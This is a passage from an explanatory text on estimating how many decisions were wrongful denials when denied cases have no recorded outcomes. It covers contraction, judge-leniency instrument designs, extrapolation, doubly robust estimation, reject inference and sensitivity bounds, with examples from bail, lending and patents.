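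The second most lenient fifth of judges jail more defendants than the most lenient fifth. They could have made all of these extra detentions from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, as ranked by the model, but only 33.2% came from that group. If stricter judges simply tolerated less risk, they would jail the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release.

That comparison uses the model's scores and the judges' decisions but no outcomes, so it doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. They might have noticed something troubling about the apparently safer defendants. To test this, Kleinberg and his co-authors compared strict judges' results with those the model would have achieved by also detaining the riskiest defendants whom lenient judges released.

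The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth, and their rate of failures to appear was 18.7% lower. They could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points if they had jailed defendants in order of the model's predicted risk. If they had kept the 13.0-point increase but followed the model's order, failures to appear would have fallen by 32.9%. Whatever the judges noticed about defendants did not make their choices better than the model's.

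One objection is that the most lenient judges were unusually good at recognising the few people who were dangerous. The model's results would then partly reflect the judges' skill, because contraction starts after they have detained those people. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this explanation.

The study also found that judges made serious mistakes by releasing defendants who were very likely to miss court. The model predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% of defendants would fail to appear, but judges released nearly half of this group. Of those they released, 56.3% failed to appear, so judges may have picked out slightly safer people within the group.

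### What the bail simulation had to assume

The study's best-known result comes from a simulation in which the city ranks every defendant by predicted risk and releases the safest. If the city released as many people as the judges did, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. If it instead allowed as many failures to appear as the judges did, it could jail 41.8% fewer people. The judges had jailed about 264 of every 1,000 defendants, so about 110 fewer people per 1,000 would be jailed.

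Contraction can't produce these figures, because the simulated policy releases people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded features. If judges had good but unrecorded reasons for jailing people, the simulation overestimates how many of them the city could safely release.

| Result | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|
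| Only 33.2% of extra detentions came from the riskiest 12.0% | Risk scores and judges' decisions |
| Strict judges could have detained 6.3 points more defendants instead of 13.0 | Outcomes of people whom lenient judges released |
| 24.7% fewer failures to appear at the same release rate | Recorded outcomes, plus estimates for jailed defendants |
| 41.8% fewer people jailed at the same rate of failures to appear | Recorded outcomes, plus estimates for jailed defendants |

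The 41.8% figure comes closest to measuring how many denials were unnecessary, but it depends on estimated outcomes. Kleinberg and his co-authors give two reasons to think the error is modest. They repeated the simulation under fairly extreme assumptions about unrecorded information and got similar results. They also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release worked much better than the judges' real decisions.

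If judges had made good use of what they saw in court, a model that imitated them without that information should have done worse than they did. The researchers conclude that the unrecorded influences, such as a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, were mostly noise. That makes it more reasonable to estimate a jailed defendant's outcome from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges released. But the finding describes judges on average, and some of their unrecorded reasons may still have been good.

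The researchers also ran the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban US counties. The outcome for this group included new arrests as well as failures to appear. The possible cut in jailing was 24.5%, still large but well below the New York figure, so the size of the gain evidently varies with the place, the period or the outcome.

### Cases that everyone denied

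Even the most lenient reviewer in the worked example denied 100 people, and contraction provides no information about their outcomes. This gap is largest where reviewers agree on whom to deny. The murder defendants in New Hampshire whom no judge may release are an extreme case, because even the most lenient judge must detain them. Similarly, if every loan officer on a team refuses applicants without a fixed address, the team's records can't show whether those applicants would have repaid.

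De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that where experts consistently make the same decision, an analyst can use their judgement in place of the missing outcome. This may help to train a model when the experts are right, but it is a poor way to look for wrongful denials. It assumes that the cases everyone denied would have gone badly, so it cannot find any wrongful denials among them.

Another approach is to ask what an even more lenient reviewer would have found. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use the near-random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes. They imagine a judge who releases almost everyone assigned to her. Her records would show how defendants in general behave, with almost nothing hidden. No real judge is that lenient, so an analyst has to estimate her results from the differences between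 real judges. Arnold and his co-authors found that correcting for the missing outcomes made their algorithms' predictions more accurate. (Researchers can also treat leniency as what economists call an instrument, to estimate the effect of a denial on the person denied.)

In 2020 Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis proposed a third approach, which models how reviewers decide. It assumes that each case has a recorded feature X and an unrecorded feature Z, both of which influence the reviewer's decision and the outcome. It also assumes that each reviewer has their own level of leniency.

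A denial then provides some evidence about Z. Suppose two applicants with identical files are both denied, one by a reviewer who approves 90% of cases and the other by a reviewer who approves only 10%. The first applicant probably had a problem that isn't in the file, but the second denial is little evidence of one. The method uses the denial to estimate Z, changes the decision to an approval, and predicts the outcome from X and the estimated Z. It does this for each case that the reviewers denied and the new rule would approve, then adds the predicted failures to the recorded ones.

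The three researchers compared their method with contraction on artificial data, where they knew every outcome. They created ten datasets of 5,000 cases, each divided among 50 reviewers whose approval rates ranged from 10% to 90%. In the basic version, both methods came close to the true failure rate, though contraction's estimates varied more. Two simpler methods did poorly. One used only the cases reviewers had approved, and the other filled in missing outcomes with a model trained on those cases.

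The researchers then limited the reviewers to approval rates of at most 50%, so contraction could evaluate new rules only up to that rate. The causal model also gave estimates for more generous rules, but its estimates became less accurate at the highest approval rates, where the data contained no similar decisions. When the researchers made the unrecorded feature five times as influential as the recorded one, contraction became less accurate while the causal model still performed well.

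A further test combined real outcomes for 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with simulated judges. The judges released people according to their scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, and the researchers hid those scores from the model under evaluation. They divided the defendants among 12, 24 or 48 judges. Contraction's error grew with the number of judges because the most lenient judges each had fewer cases, about 129 when there were 48 judges. The causal model used every judge's cases and had a lower error in all three setups.

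These tests favoured the causal model to some extent. The artificial data followed the same kind of equations as the model, and the invented judges in Florida followed a score designed to predict reoffending. Real reviewers may be less sensible. The model also assumes that no unrecorded feature makes both denial more likely and failure less likely. It therefore can't represent a reviewer whose prejudice leads him to reject the safer of two similar applicants, so it could underestimate wrongful denials in the offices where they are most common.

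### When one automated default replaces the reviewers

Contraction depends on human reviewers differing in leniency, and institutions often adopt software to eliminate such differences. When a single automated threshold decides every case, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, there is no lenient reviewer to start from, so contraction can use only the cases the software approved.

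An auditor can use those approvals to test a still stricter rule. If the software approves 700 of 1,000 cases, contraction can estimate the harm from cutting approvals to 600, but not the harm from the existing 300 denials. The problem gets worse if competing lenders buy the same model. They will then all refuse the same applicants, and none will find out whether those applicants would have repaid.

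An institution in this position can first look for a substitute in its own records from before automation. An auditor could run the present software on the cases that the most lenient human reviewers approved in that period. This works only if the old files contain the information that the software needs. Conditions may also have changed since then. In the worked example, 55 of the 200 extra denials would have prevented a failure. If the risk of failure in that group has since risen by half, the same denials would prevent about 83 failures, and the default would lose 1.4 good cases per failure prevented instead of 2.6.

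Kleinberg and his co-authors addressed a related concern by training their model on one period and testing it on a later one. An institution could similarly check whether cases the software still approves fail as often as comparable cases did before automation. If they do, the old outcomes are more believable, although conditions might have changed only for the people the software now denies.

Another office may still use human reviewers or a lower cut-off, but its applicants may differ, because people don't choose their local office at random. If the office in a prosperous town approves 90% of applications and the one in a poor town approves 70%, the first may have better applicants. An auditor who applied the prosperous town's results to the poor town would probably count too many wrongful denials. The comparison is much safer if a central system assigns cases to offices without regard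 to the cases' content.

An older, more lenient threshold in the same software often provides the clearest evidence. Suppose a lender raised its cut-off from 600 to 620 two years ago. Its older records include applicants who scored from 600 to 619 and received loans, so their repayments show how many reliable borrowers the stricter cut-off would have turned away. The software approved everyone in that range and used only information in the file, so the auditor needs neither a lenient reviewer nor random assignment. But these records include nobody who scored below 600, and they become outdated like any others.

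None of these substitutes covers people whom every earlier rule would also have denied. Some evidence about them may come from cases that the software defers to human reviewers instead of denying. If the institution assigns those cases to reviewers at random, and some reviewers approve many more than others do, it can apply contraction to the deferred cases alone. This requires reviewers willing to disagree with the software, and Albright's findings on bail suggest that they may hesitate if they expect blame for a bad approval. An institution without such reviewers can approve a small random share of the cases it would otherwise deny and use those approvals as the lenient comparison.

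## Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers to estimate the effect of denial

Contraction uses a lenient reviewer's cases to test a rule that nobody has applied yet. Researchers can also use differences in leniency to estimate the effects of existing denials. If files are assigned to reviewers at random, some applicants are denied only because they got a strict reviewer, and researchers can measure how denial affected them. Economists call such an assignment an *instrument*, a source of variation in the decision that is unrelated to the case itself.

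### The two-reviewer estimate

Suppose an agency lends people money to buy a vehicle for work. It randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 800 and the strict one approves 600. A year later, 720 of the lenient officer's applicants have a job, compared with 690 of the strict officer's. Both counts include applicants who were denied.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance. If the officers affect employment only through their loan decisions, the 30 extra jobs must come from the 200 extra approvals:

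(72% − 69%) / (80% − 60%) = 3 / 20 = 15 percentage points

To see why, let D_L and D_S be the decisions that the lenient and strict officers would make on the same application. Let W(1) and W(0) be the applicant's employment with and without the loan. The average outcome among the lenient officer's applicants is the average of W(0) + D_L × [W(1) − W(0)]. For the strict officer, D_S replaces D_L. Subtracting the strict officer's average from the lenient officer's removes W(0) and leaves the average of (D_L − D_S) × [W(1) − W(0)].

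If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, D_L − D_S is 1 for the 20% of applicants on whom they differ and 0 for everybody else. The difference in outcomes is therefore 20% of the average effect on those applicants, and dividing by 20% gives the effect itself. These are the hidden groups behind the example:

| | Applicants | Employed, if the lenient officer decides | Employed, if the strict officer decides |
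|---|---|---|---|
| Both would approve | 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Only the lenient officer would approve | 200 | 140 | 110 |
| Both would deny | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 690 |

Among approved applicants, 79% have jobs, compared with 52% of denied applicants. This 27-point gap overstates the effect of denial on the contested applicants, because officers tend to approve people who would have found work anyway.

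The 15-point estimate applies only to the 200 applicants on whom the officers would differ. The loan might matter much more, or much less, to the 200 whom both would deny. The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 applications per officer, the 3-point difference in employment has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and dividing by 0.2 gives the 15-point estimate a margin of about 20 points. Studies of this kind therefore often need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

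We can count wrongful denials with the same division. In the contraction example, the lenient reviewer approved 900 of 1,000 cases, of which 810 went well, while her colleague approved 700, of which 650 went well. The extra 200 approvals produced 160 more good outcomes, so about 80% of the contested cases that the colleague denied would have gone well.

### What denial does to a person

The method suits outcomes that are recorded whatever the decision. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, used court and tax records to compare defendants assigned by chance to lenient or strict bail judges. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It also reduced formal employment and the receipt of government benefits tied to work and taxes, and it had no net effect on future crime. An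 earlier version of the study, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016), reported that detention reduced crime and missed court dates before trial, but described the evidence on employment as only suggestive.

The researchers' explanation is that detention weakens a defendant's position in plea negotiations, and that the resulting conviction makes it harder to find a job. Detention can cause this harm even when the denial was correct. A defendant who would have missed a hearing if released may still plead guilty and lose his job because he was in jail.

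Patent decisions are a closer parallel to an agency refusing a benefit. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026), a manual for studies of this kind, reanalyses data on 32,514 first-time applications by US startups. Examiners approved 65% of them, and 40% of the startups later applied for another patent. Among contested applications, approval raised the chance of applying again by 17 percentage points (95% range about 7 to 28) and the chance of later obtaining another patent by 26 points.

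These estimates depend on how researchers measure leniency when there are many examiners. If an examiner handled only 20 applications, each decision changes her measured approval rate by 5 percentage points. A startup with a strong application therefore makes its examiner look more lenient, and the analysis partly compares approved applicants with denied ones. The standard technique, two-stage least squares, put the effect on applying again at 23.2 points, almost the same as the 23.4 from a simple comparison. The manual recommends leaving out each application when measuring its examiner's leniency, which gives the estimate of 17 points. The standard technique also gave a margin of error less than a third as large, so its estimate was probably biased and its margin of error too small.

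Researchers can't identify individual contested cases, but they can estimate what those cases have in common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors found no statistically significant difference between contested applications and all applications on eight characteristics. But among applications also filed in Europe, the European Patent Office approved 37% overall and an estimated 20% of the contested ones. The gap could be due to chance, or the contested applications might have been weaker than average.

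### Extrapolating to the approval of everyone

An institution may also want to know how all its denied cases would have turned out, including those that every reviewer denies. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull needed this information for *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), a study of New York City judges, who released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Part of that gap might reflect different risks of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

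To measure those risks, the researchers estimated the results of the very lenient imaginary judge described earlier. For each race, they took three steps.

1. Calculate each judge's release rate and the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released.
2. Fit a line or curve through the judges' results.
3. Extend it to a release rate of 100%.

For example, suppose loan officers who approve 60%, 70% and 80% of applicants have default rates of 6%, 7% and 8% among their borrowers. Extending this trend in a straight line to full approval gives a default rate of 10%, or 100 of every 1,000 applicants. The strictest officer's 600 borrowers include 36 of those defaulters, so the other 64 are among the 400 people he denied. The other 336 people he denied would have repaid, so he wrongly denied them. If the trend curved upwards and reached 14%, he would have wrongly denied 296. The officers'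 records can't show which estimate is right, because no officer approved more than 80% of applicants.

With misconduct rates for all defendants, Arnold and his co-authors could compare how often judges released white and Black defendants who posed the same risk. By their most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 percentage points remained, which was 62% of the original gap.

*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) repeats the extrapolations with the same judges' results and also calculates how far the answer could vary without any assumption about the shape of the line. Its figures include the misconduct rate that jailed defendants would have had if released.

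| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Misconduct among the released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| Misconduct among the jailed, if released: straight line | 56.3% | 54.8% |
| Quadratic curve | 65.6% | 66.4% |
| Line fitted mainly to the most lenient judges | 68.3% | 61.3% |
| No assumed shape | 30.8% to 67.9% | 31.9% to 79.2% |

Subtracting these rates from 100% gives the share of detentions that were wrongful denials. The three extrapolations put it between 32% and 44% for Black defendants and between 34% and 45% for white defendants. Without an assumed shape, the ranges widen to 32–69% and 21–68%, before allowing for sampling error. Even the most lenient tenth of judges released only about 80% of Black defendants and 83% of white defendants, so the extrapolations span a wide range of release rates with little data. The conclusion about race is more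 robust, because even without an assumed shape, the gap between equally risky Black and white defendants is 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

### How the assumptions can fail

Like contraction, all these comparisons require that cases reach reviewers by chance. US patent applications first go to specialist groups, and many of these groups then assign each application by the last digit of its serial number or give it to the next free examiner. Researchers must therefore compare examiners only within the same group and period. They can then check whether lenient examiners still received unusual applications. In the manual's data, seven of eight recorded characteristics showed no statistically significant imbalance at the 5% level.

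The reviewer must also affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. This assumption fails if a judge who often grants release also imposes lighter fines, or if a lenient patent examiner also works faster and spares startups a long wait. In the loan example, suppose the lenient officer also gives all her applicants job advice that raises their employment rate by 1 percentage point. Because the method divides the difference in employment by the 0.2 difference in approval rates, the advice creates an error of 5 percentage points in the estimated effect of a loan. Where records exist, researchers can test for such problems by treating the fine or the waiting time as the outcome.

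The third assumption is *monotonicity*, meaning that a more lenient reviewer would approve everyone a stricter one would. In effect, all reviewers must rank cases in the same order and differ only in their threshold for approval. This assumption fails if one judge worries most about drug offences and another about violence, or if some reviewers are better at assessing risk. Arnold and colleagues' extrapolation doesn't need monotonicity, but the two-reviewer estimate generally does when effects differ between people.

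Suppose the lenient loan officer would approve 250 people whom the strict one would deny, but would deny 50 whom the strict one would approve. Their approval rates still differ by 20 points. If a loan raises the chance of a job by 4 points for the 250 and by 30 points for the 50, the lenient officer's decisions lead to 10 more jobs in the first group and 15 fewer in the second than the strict officer's would. The estimated effect of a loan is then −5 / 200, or −2.5 points, even though loans help people in both groups.

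With many reviewers, a weaker condition is enough to keep the estimate a sensible average. For each case, the reviewers who would approve it must be more lenient, on average, than those who would deny it. Henrik Sigstad studied court panels, where several judges rule on the same case, and found that strict monotonicity often failed, but the disagreements were too small to bias estimates much.

Most institutions never give the same case to two reviewers, so researchers look for indirect signs. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tests a consequence of all three assumptions together. If lenient reviewers approve everyone that strict ones do and some others, the number of approved cases with any particular outcome can't fall as leniency rises. If 60 of the strict officer's 600 borrowers default but only 45 of the lenient officer's 800 do, at least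 one assumption is wrong, unless the difference is due to chance.

An older test by Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie would not detect this problem. It checks whether reviewers' average outcomes differ by more than their approval rates could explain, and here the 20-point difference in approvals could explain the 1.5-point difference in defaults.

Coulibaly and colleagues applied both tests to 331,971 Philadelphia cases from an earlier study, in which detention raised the likelihood of conviction by 13%. The new test rejected the assumptions for robbery, drug sales and drug possession, but not for assault or for all cases together. The older test didn't reject them for any of these groups at the 5% level. The new test's result for all cases together is weak reassurance, because a magistrate who releases everyone a stricter colleague would release must also do so among drug defendants. However,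 a rejection doesn't identify which assumption failed.

### Making strict judges match lenient ones

Suppose New York required the stricter 90% of its judges to release as large a share of defendants as the most lenient tenth do. Kolesár and colleagues show that monotonicity, even if it holds, can't help predict how the newly released people would behave. Monotonicity describes how judges rank defendants now, but strict judges could meet the new quota by releasing people whom no judge currently releases, and the data contain nothing about how those people would behave.

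The researchers replace monotonicity with two other assumptions. The first is that each judge would still release everyone she releases now, which seems reasonable for a quota. The second is that a stricter judge under the quota would still jail, on average, no more than 2.5% of the Black defendants and 2.1% of the white defendants whom a judge in the most lenient tenth would release.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
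|---|---|---|
| Extra releases per 100 defendants | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| Misconduct among them, if the lenient judges took over every case | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| If strict judges chose whom to release, without the cap | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| If strict judges chose, with the cap | 44.9% to 58.0% | 35.7% to 76.9% |
| 95% confidence interval, with the cap | 26.3% to 76.7% | 17.0% to 91.1% |

With the cap, between 42% and 55% of the newly released Black defendants would commit no misconduct, so detaining them now counts as a wrongful denial. For white defendants, the range is 23% to 64%. Sampling error widens both ranges considerably.

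The weak point is the cap, which the researchers derived from Sigstad's data on appeal judges in São Paulo, using a model in which lenient and strict judges' assessments of a case had a correlation of 0.989. Those judges sat together on panels and might have disagreed more if they had ruled alone, as New York bail judges do. Kleinberg and colleagues found evidence that bail judges' unrecorded reasons were mostly noise, which also suggests more disagreement in New York. If New York judges do disagree more, the cap should be looser and the ranges wider.

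The same difficulty arises when the outcome of interest is how a decision affects a person. Kolesár and colleagues reanalysed 67,060 minor criminal cases from Suffolk County, Massachusetts, where some prosecutors dropped cases much more often than others. For defendants whose cases some prosecutors would drop and others would not, dropping the case reduced the estimated chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 28.8 percentage points. Giving every case to the most lenient tenth of prosecutors would reduce the overall rate of new complaints by an estimated 1.7 points. But if the other prosecutors had to drop just as many cases and could choose which ones, then without further assumptions the effect could be anything from a 9-point fall to a 9-point rise.

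An institution can therefore predict the result of reassigning cases to lenient reviewers more confidently than the result of telling strict reviewers to approve more people, because the strict reviewers might choose different people than the lenient ones would.

### Training a model on several reviewers' decisions

Differences between reviewers can also help train a model that predicts outcomes for everyone, including people past reviewers denied. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes two ways to do this.

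We can apply the two-reviewer calculation to each group of applicants with the same recorded features. If the lenient officer approves 20 percentage points more of a group than the strict officer, and 16 points more of the group repay, the model estimates an 80% chance of repayment for the whole group. The contested applicants' rate applies to the whole group only if, among people with identical files, how much the choice of officer affects a person's approval is unrelated to that person's chance of repaying. This condition holds if the file contains everything that predicts repayment. It also holds if unrecorded facts change every officer's approval probability by the same amount, but real officers may well differ in how they use an interview.

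The other way replaces the single estimate with a range of possible repayment rates for each group. The model then learns to limit its errors in the worst case. If l and u are the ends of the range, the method gives the group a weight of

w = max(2u − 1, 0) + min(2l − 1, 0)

A positive weight pushes the model toward predicting that the group will repay, and a negative weight pushes it the other way. A range of 81% to 91% gives a weight of 0.82, which is a strong push toward predicting repayment. A range of 30% to 90% gives only 0.4, and a range of 10% to 60% gives −0.6.

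The researchers tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned the applications to them at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers denied. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden feature related to repayment. As that feature became more influential, the new methods outperformed a model trained only on approved loans by a wider margin. Reweighting the approved loans by their recorded features did not clearly improve the results.

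The version that used ranges did better even when the condition for exact estimates held, perhaps because dividing by a small difference in approval rates produces unstable results. But the test included only applicants who had received a real loan, so it left out everyone the original lender had refused.

For a group that every officer denies, the range is 0% to 100% and the weight is zero. The group then has no effect on training, and the model's predictions for those applicants depend entirely on data from other applicants. Once a single automated threshold has replaced the officers, the same is true of every group below the threshold.

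## Modelling denied cases and bounding what the records omit

An institution that can't compare lenient and strict reviewers still has files on the people it denied. An analyst can find approved cases with similar files and assume that the denied ones would have turned out the same way. If that assumption seems too strong, the analyst can assume a limit on how much the outcomes would have differed, which gives a range of answers instead of a single number.

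### Three estimates from recorded features

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, and its files show only whether each applicant's income is steady or irregular.

| | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 600 | 480 | 456 | 120 |
| Irregular income | 400 | 100 | 70 | 300 |

Let m(X) be the repayment rate among approved applicants with features X, which is 95% for steady incomes and 70% for irregular ones. Let e(X) be the share of all applicants with features X that the lender approved, which is 80% for steady incomes and 25% for irregular ones. Y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who didn't.

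*Outcome regression* predicts what each denied applicant would have done and adds up the predictions:

wrongful denials = sum over denied applicants of m(X) = 120 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.70 = 324

*Inverse-probability weighting* uses only the approved applicants, but makes each one stand in for the denied applicants who resemble them:

wrongful denials = sum over approved applicants of Y × [1 − e(X)] / e(X) = 456 × 0.25 + 70 × 3 = 324

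The lender denied three irregular earners for each one it approved, so each approved irregular earner has a weight of 3. (The more common weight, 1 / e(X), makes approved applicants represent everyone who applied.) Applying the 91% repayment rate of all borrowers to the 420 denied applicants would have given 381 repayments, without accounting for the high share of irregular earners among them.

The two methods agree here because the file has only one feature. With hundreds of features, the analyst needs one model to estimate m(X) and another to estimate e(X), and either could be wrong. The *doubly robust* estimate combines them:

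wrongful denials = sum over denied applicants of m(X) + sum over approved applicants of (Y − m(X)) × [1 − e(X)] / e(X)

The second sum compares the repayment model's predictions with the outcomes the lender knows, and corrects the prediction by the weighted error. Suppose the repayment model predicts that 85% of the irregular earners would repay instead of 70%, or the approval model puts their approval rate at a third instead of a quarter.

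| Wrongful denials of irregular earners | Outcome regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Repayment model wrong | 255 | 210 | 210 |
| Approval model wrong | 210 | 140 | 210 |
| Both wrong | 255 | 140 | 225 |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either model is correct. If both are wrong, its error depends on the product of their errors, so halving both models' errors cuts the estimate's error to about a quarter.

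### Why a fixed threshold defeats all three

All three estimates require that the files contain all the relevant information. They also require overlap, which here means that e(X) is above zero for every kind of applicant. A strict automated cut-off violates the overlap requirement.

With a cut-off, e(X) is 1 for everyone above it and 0 for everyone below. Each approved applicant's weight is then (1 − 1) / 1 = 0, so weighting gives an estimate of zero wrongful denials, however many there were. The correction in the doubly robust estimate also disappears, leaving only outcome regression, which still gives an estimate but has to extrapolate because nobody who resembles the denied applicants got a loan.

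This matters more further below the cut-off. Suppose a lender approves credit scores of 620 and above, and the repayment rate falls by 2 percentage points for every 20 points of score, from 95% for scores of 680–699 to 89% for 620–639. A straight line predicts 87% for scores of 600–619 and 77% for 500–519. If each fall below the cut-off is instead 1 percentage point larger than the last, which fits the lender's records equally well, the rates are 86% and 56%.

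Estimates also become fragile when overlap almost fails. If a lender approves one in 200 applicants of some kind, each approval represents 199 denials. With ten such approvals, one more default would lower the estimated number of wrongful denials by 199.

### Whether reject inference helps lenders

Reject inference in credit scoring uses similar methods, mainly to train better models. Coston and colleagues chose extrapolation over reweighting for their method after finding that extrapolation could produce smaller gaps in predicted risk between groups.

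Another technique, self-learning, trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label some rejected applicants as good or bad, and then trains a new model on both groups. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* reported that its version outperformed earlier reject inference methods on a real credit dataset. If the first model underestimates the risk of some rejected applicants, it labels them as good borrowers, and the second model learns from those labels as if the applicants had repaid. A test that used the same labels would count these errors as correct predictions, so the study also proposed a way to compare methods without assigning outcomes to rejected applicants.

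*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) had stronger evidence, because it tested models on data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. It found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve scoring models, and that correcting how models are evaluated was more promising. Using a Bayesian evaluation method to decide what share of applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

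More recent work hasn't changed this conclusion. The method in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) repeatedly labels rejected applicants, using outlier detection and the model's confidence to choose which ones. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, another account of the same method, reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and performance on measures designed for reject inference. Without repayment data for rejected applicants, it is hard to know which a lender should prioritize.

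When such a method labels a rejected applicant "good", an auditor shouldn't count that applicant as a known wrongful denial. The label is a prediction from approved cases, so it fails in the same circumstances as outcome regression.

### Using expert agreement as evidence

The proposal by De-Arteaga and colleagues to use experts' agreement in place of missing outcomes has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions from the file. Every case has a decision, so selective labels don't affect this step.
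2. Find the cases with a very low predicted chance of approval. The researchers used a limit of 5%.
3. Record the outcome that the experts expected for those cases.
4. Train the outcome model on these cases together with the approved ones. Weighting can correct for the remaining differences between approved and denied cases.

The researchers tested the method on the Allegheny County hotline data, using only the first report about each of 47,305 children. The method made no difference to overall accuracy on the real data, probably because the model could confidently predict few of the workers' dismissals. It did correct the model's predictions in the partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed that data so that the workers were right.

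In most offices only one person decides each case, so the records don't directly show whether colleagues would agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each worker's past decisions influence a prediction. A confident prediction that depends on many workers' decisions suggests a shared practice, while one that depends on a single worker's may reflect a personal habit. On the hotline data, this method improved precision for cases that workers considered high risk but that the recorded outcome, removal of the child from home, did not fully capture.

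The method fails when experts share a mistaken belief. Suppose a lender's officers all refuse 200 applicants without a fixed address, 150 of whom would have repaid. The method records all 200 as defaults. A model trained on those records learns to refuse such applicants, and an audit that uses the same records finds no wrongful denials when there were 150.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing the experts' decisions across demographic groups, but don't regard the result as conclusive. Groups can differ in real risk, and a comparison by race might not reveal a prejudice against people without a fixed address.

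The method would be especially misleading for a cautious automated default. A program always makes the same decision about the same file, so every case below its cut-off would pass the test for consistency. In the example of 10,000 cases, the method would treat all 3,000 denials as correct.

### From a single estimate to a range

Without an assumption about how the 3,000 denied cases would have turned out, the number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0 to 3,000. To narrow the range, suppose that people made the decisions and that 500 of the 7,000 approved cases closely resemble the denied ones. Of those 500, 200 went badly, a failure rate of 40%, compared with 5% for all approved cases. If 40% of the denied cases would also have gone badly, the other 1,800 denials were wrongful.

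But the reviewers may have had good reasons, missing from the files, for denying some of these people and approving others. The analyst can allow for this by assuming that unrecorded information raises the odds of failure among the denied by some factor Γ. (The odds are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success.) If the lookalikes fail at rate p, the denied cases would fail at rate

q = Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

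At a failure rate of 40%, the odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 2 to 3. Tripling them gives 2 to 1, which is a failure rate of 67%, so 1,000 of the denials were wrongful. If Γ is somewhere between 1 and 3, the number of wrongful denials is therefore between 1,000 and 1,800. (Those limits don't include sampling error, which could be considerable with only 500 lookalikes.)

| Γ | Failure rate among the denied, if approved | Wrongful denials | Share of all good cases denied |
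|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1,800 | 21.3% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1,500 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 57% | 1,286 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 67% | 1,000 | 13.1% |
| 5 | 77% | 692 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 87% | 391 | 5.6% |

The analyst can't estimate Γ from the records and so has to argue for a plausible limit. One way is to compare Γ with the effect of a recorded factor. If a past default doubles the odds of failure, a Γ of 3 implies that reviewers knew something considerably more informative than that. The hidden fact would have to raise the odds more than threefold, since some denied applicants would lack it and some approved ones would have it.

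Estimates from other settings can also help. The straight-line estimates for New York bail in the reanalysis by Kolesár and colleagues imply that the odds of misconduct were 2.6 times as high for jailed Black defendants as for released Black defendants, and 3.3 times as high for jailed white defendants as for released white defendants. Recorded features such as past convictions would explain part of these differences, so the factor for unrecorded information alone would probably be smaller.

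A lower limit of 1 on Γ is justified only if reviewers' unrecorded reasons were at worst useless. If prejudice led them to deny the safer of two similar applicants, Γ could be below 1. At 0.5, only 25% of the denied cases would fail, and 2,250 denials would be wrongful.

An analyst can also work backwards from a claim. If the institution says it denies fewer than 15% of its good cases, Γ must be above about 2.3 for the claim to be true. The institution would then need to explain what its reviewers knew that was so informative.

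### A general method for setting limits

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this reasoning into a general method. Let f₁(X) be the failure rate among approved cases with features X, and f₀(X) the rate at which denied cases with the same features would have failed. The analyst sets limits on the difference between them:

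δ(X) = f₀(X) − f₁(X)

The failure rate for all cases with those features, if the institution approved everyone, is then

f(X) = f₁(X) + [1 − e(X)] × δ(X)

Setting δ(X) to zero assumes that the files omit nothing relevant. Letting it vary from −f₁(X) to 1 − f₁(X) assumes nothing and brings back the widest range. In the example above, f₁(X) is 40% and δ(X) is between 0 and 27 percentage points.

The analyst can choose the limits in several ways. Rambachan and his co-authors mainly multiply the failure rate rather than the odds. At a failure rate of 40%, tripling the odds raises the rate to about 67%, whereas tripling the rate would give an impossible 120%. Multiplying the rate works better for rare outcomes such as loan defaults.

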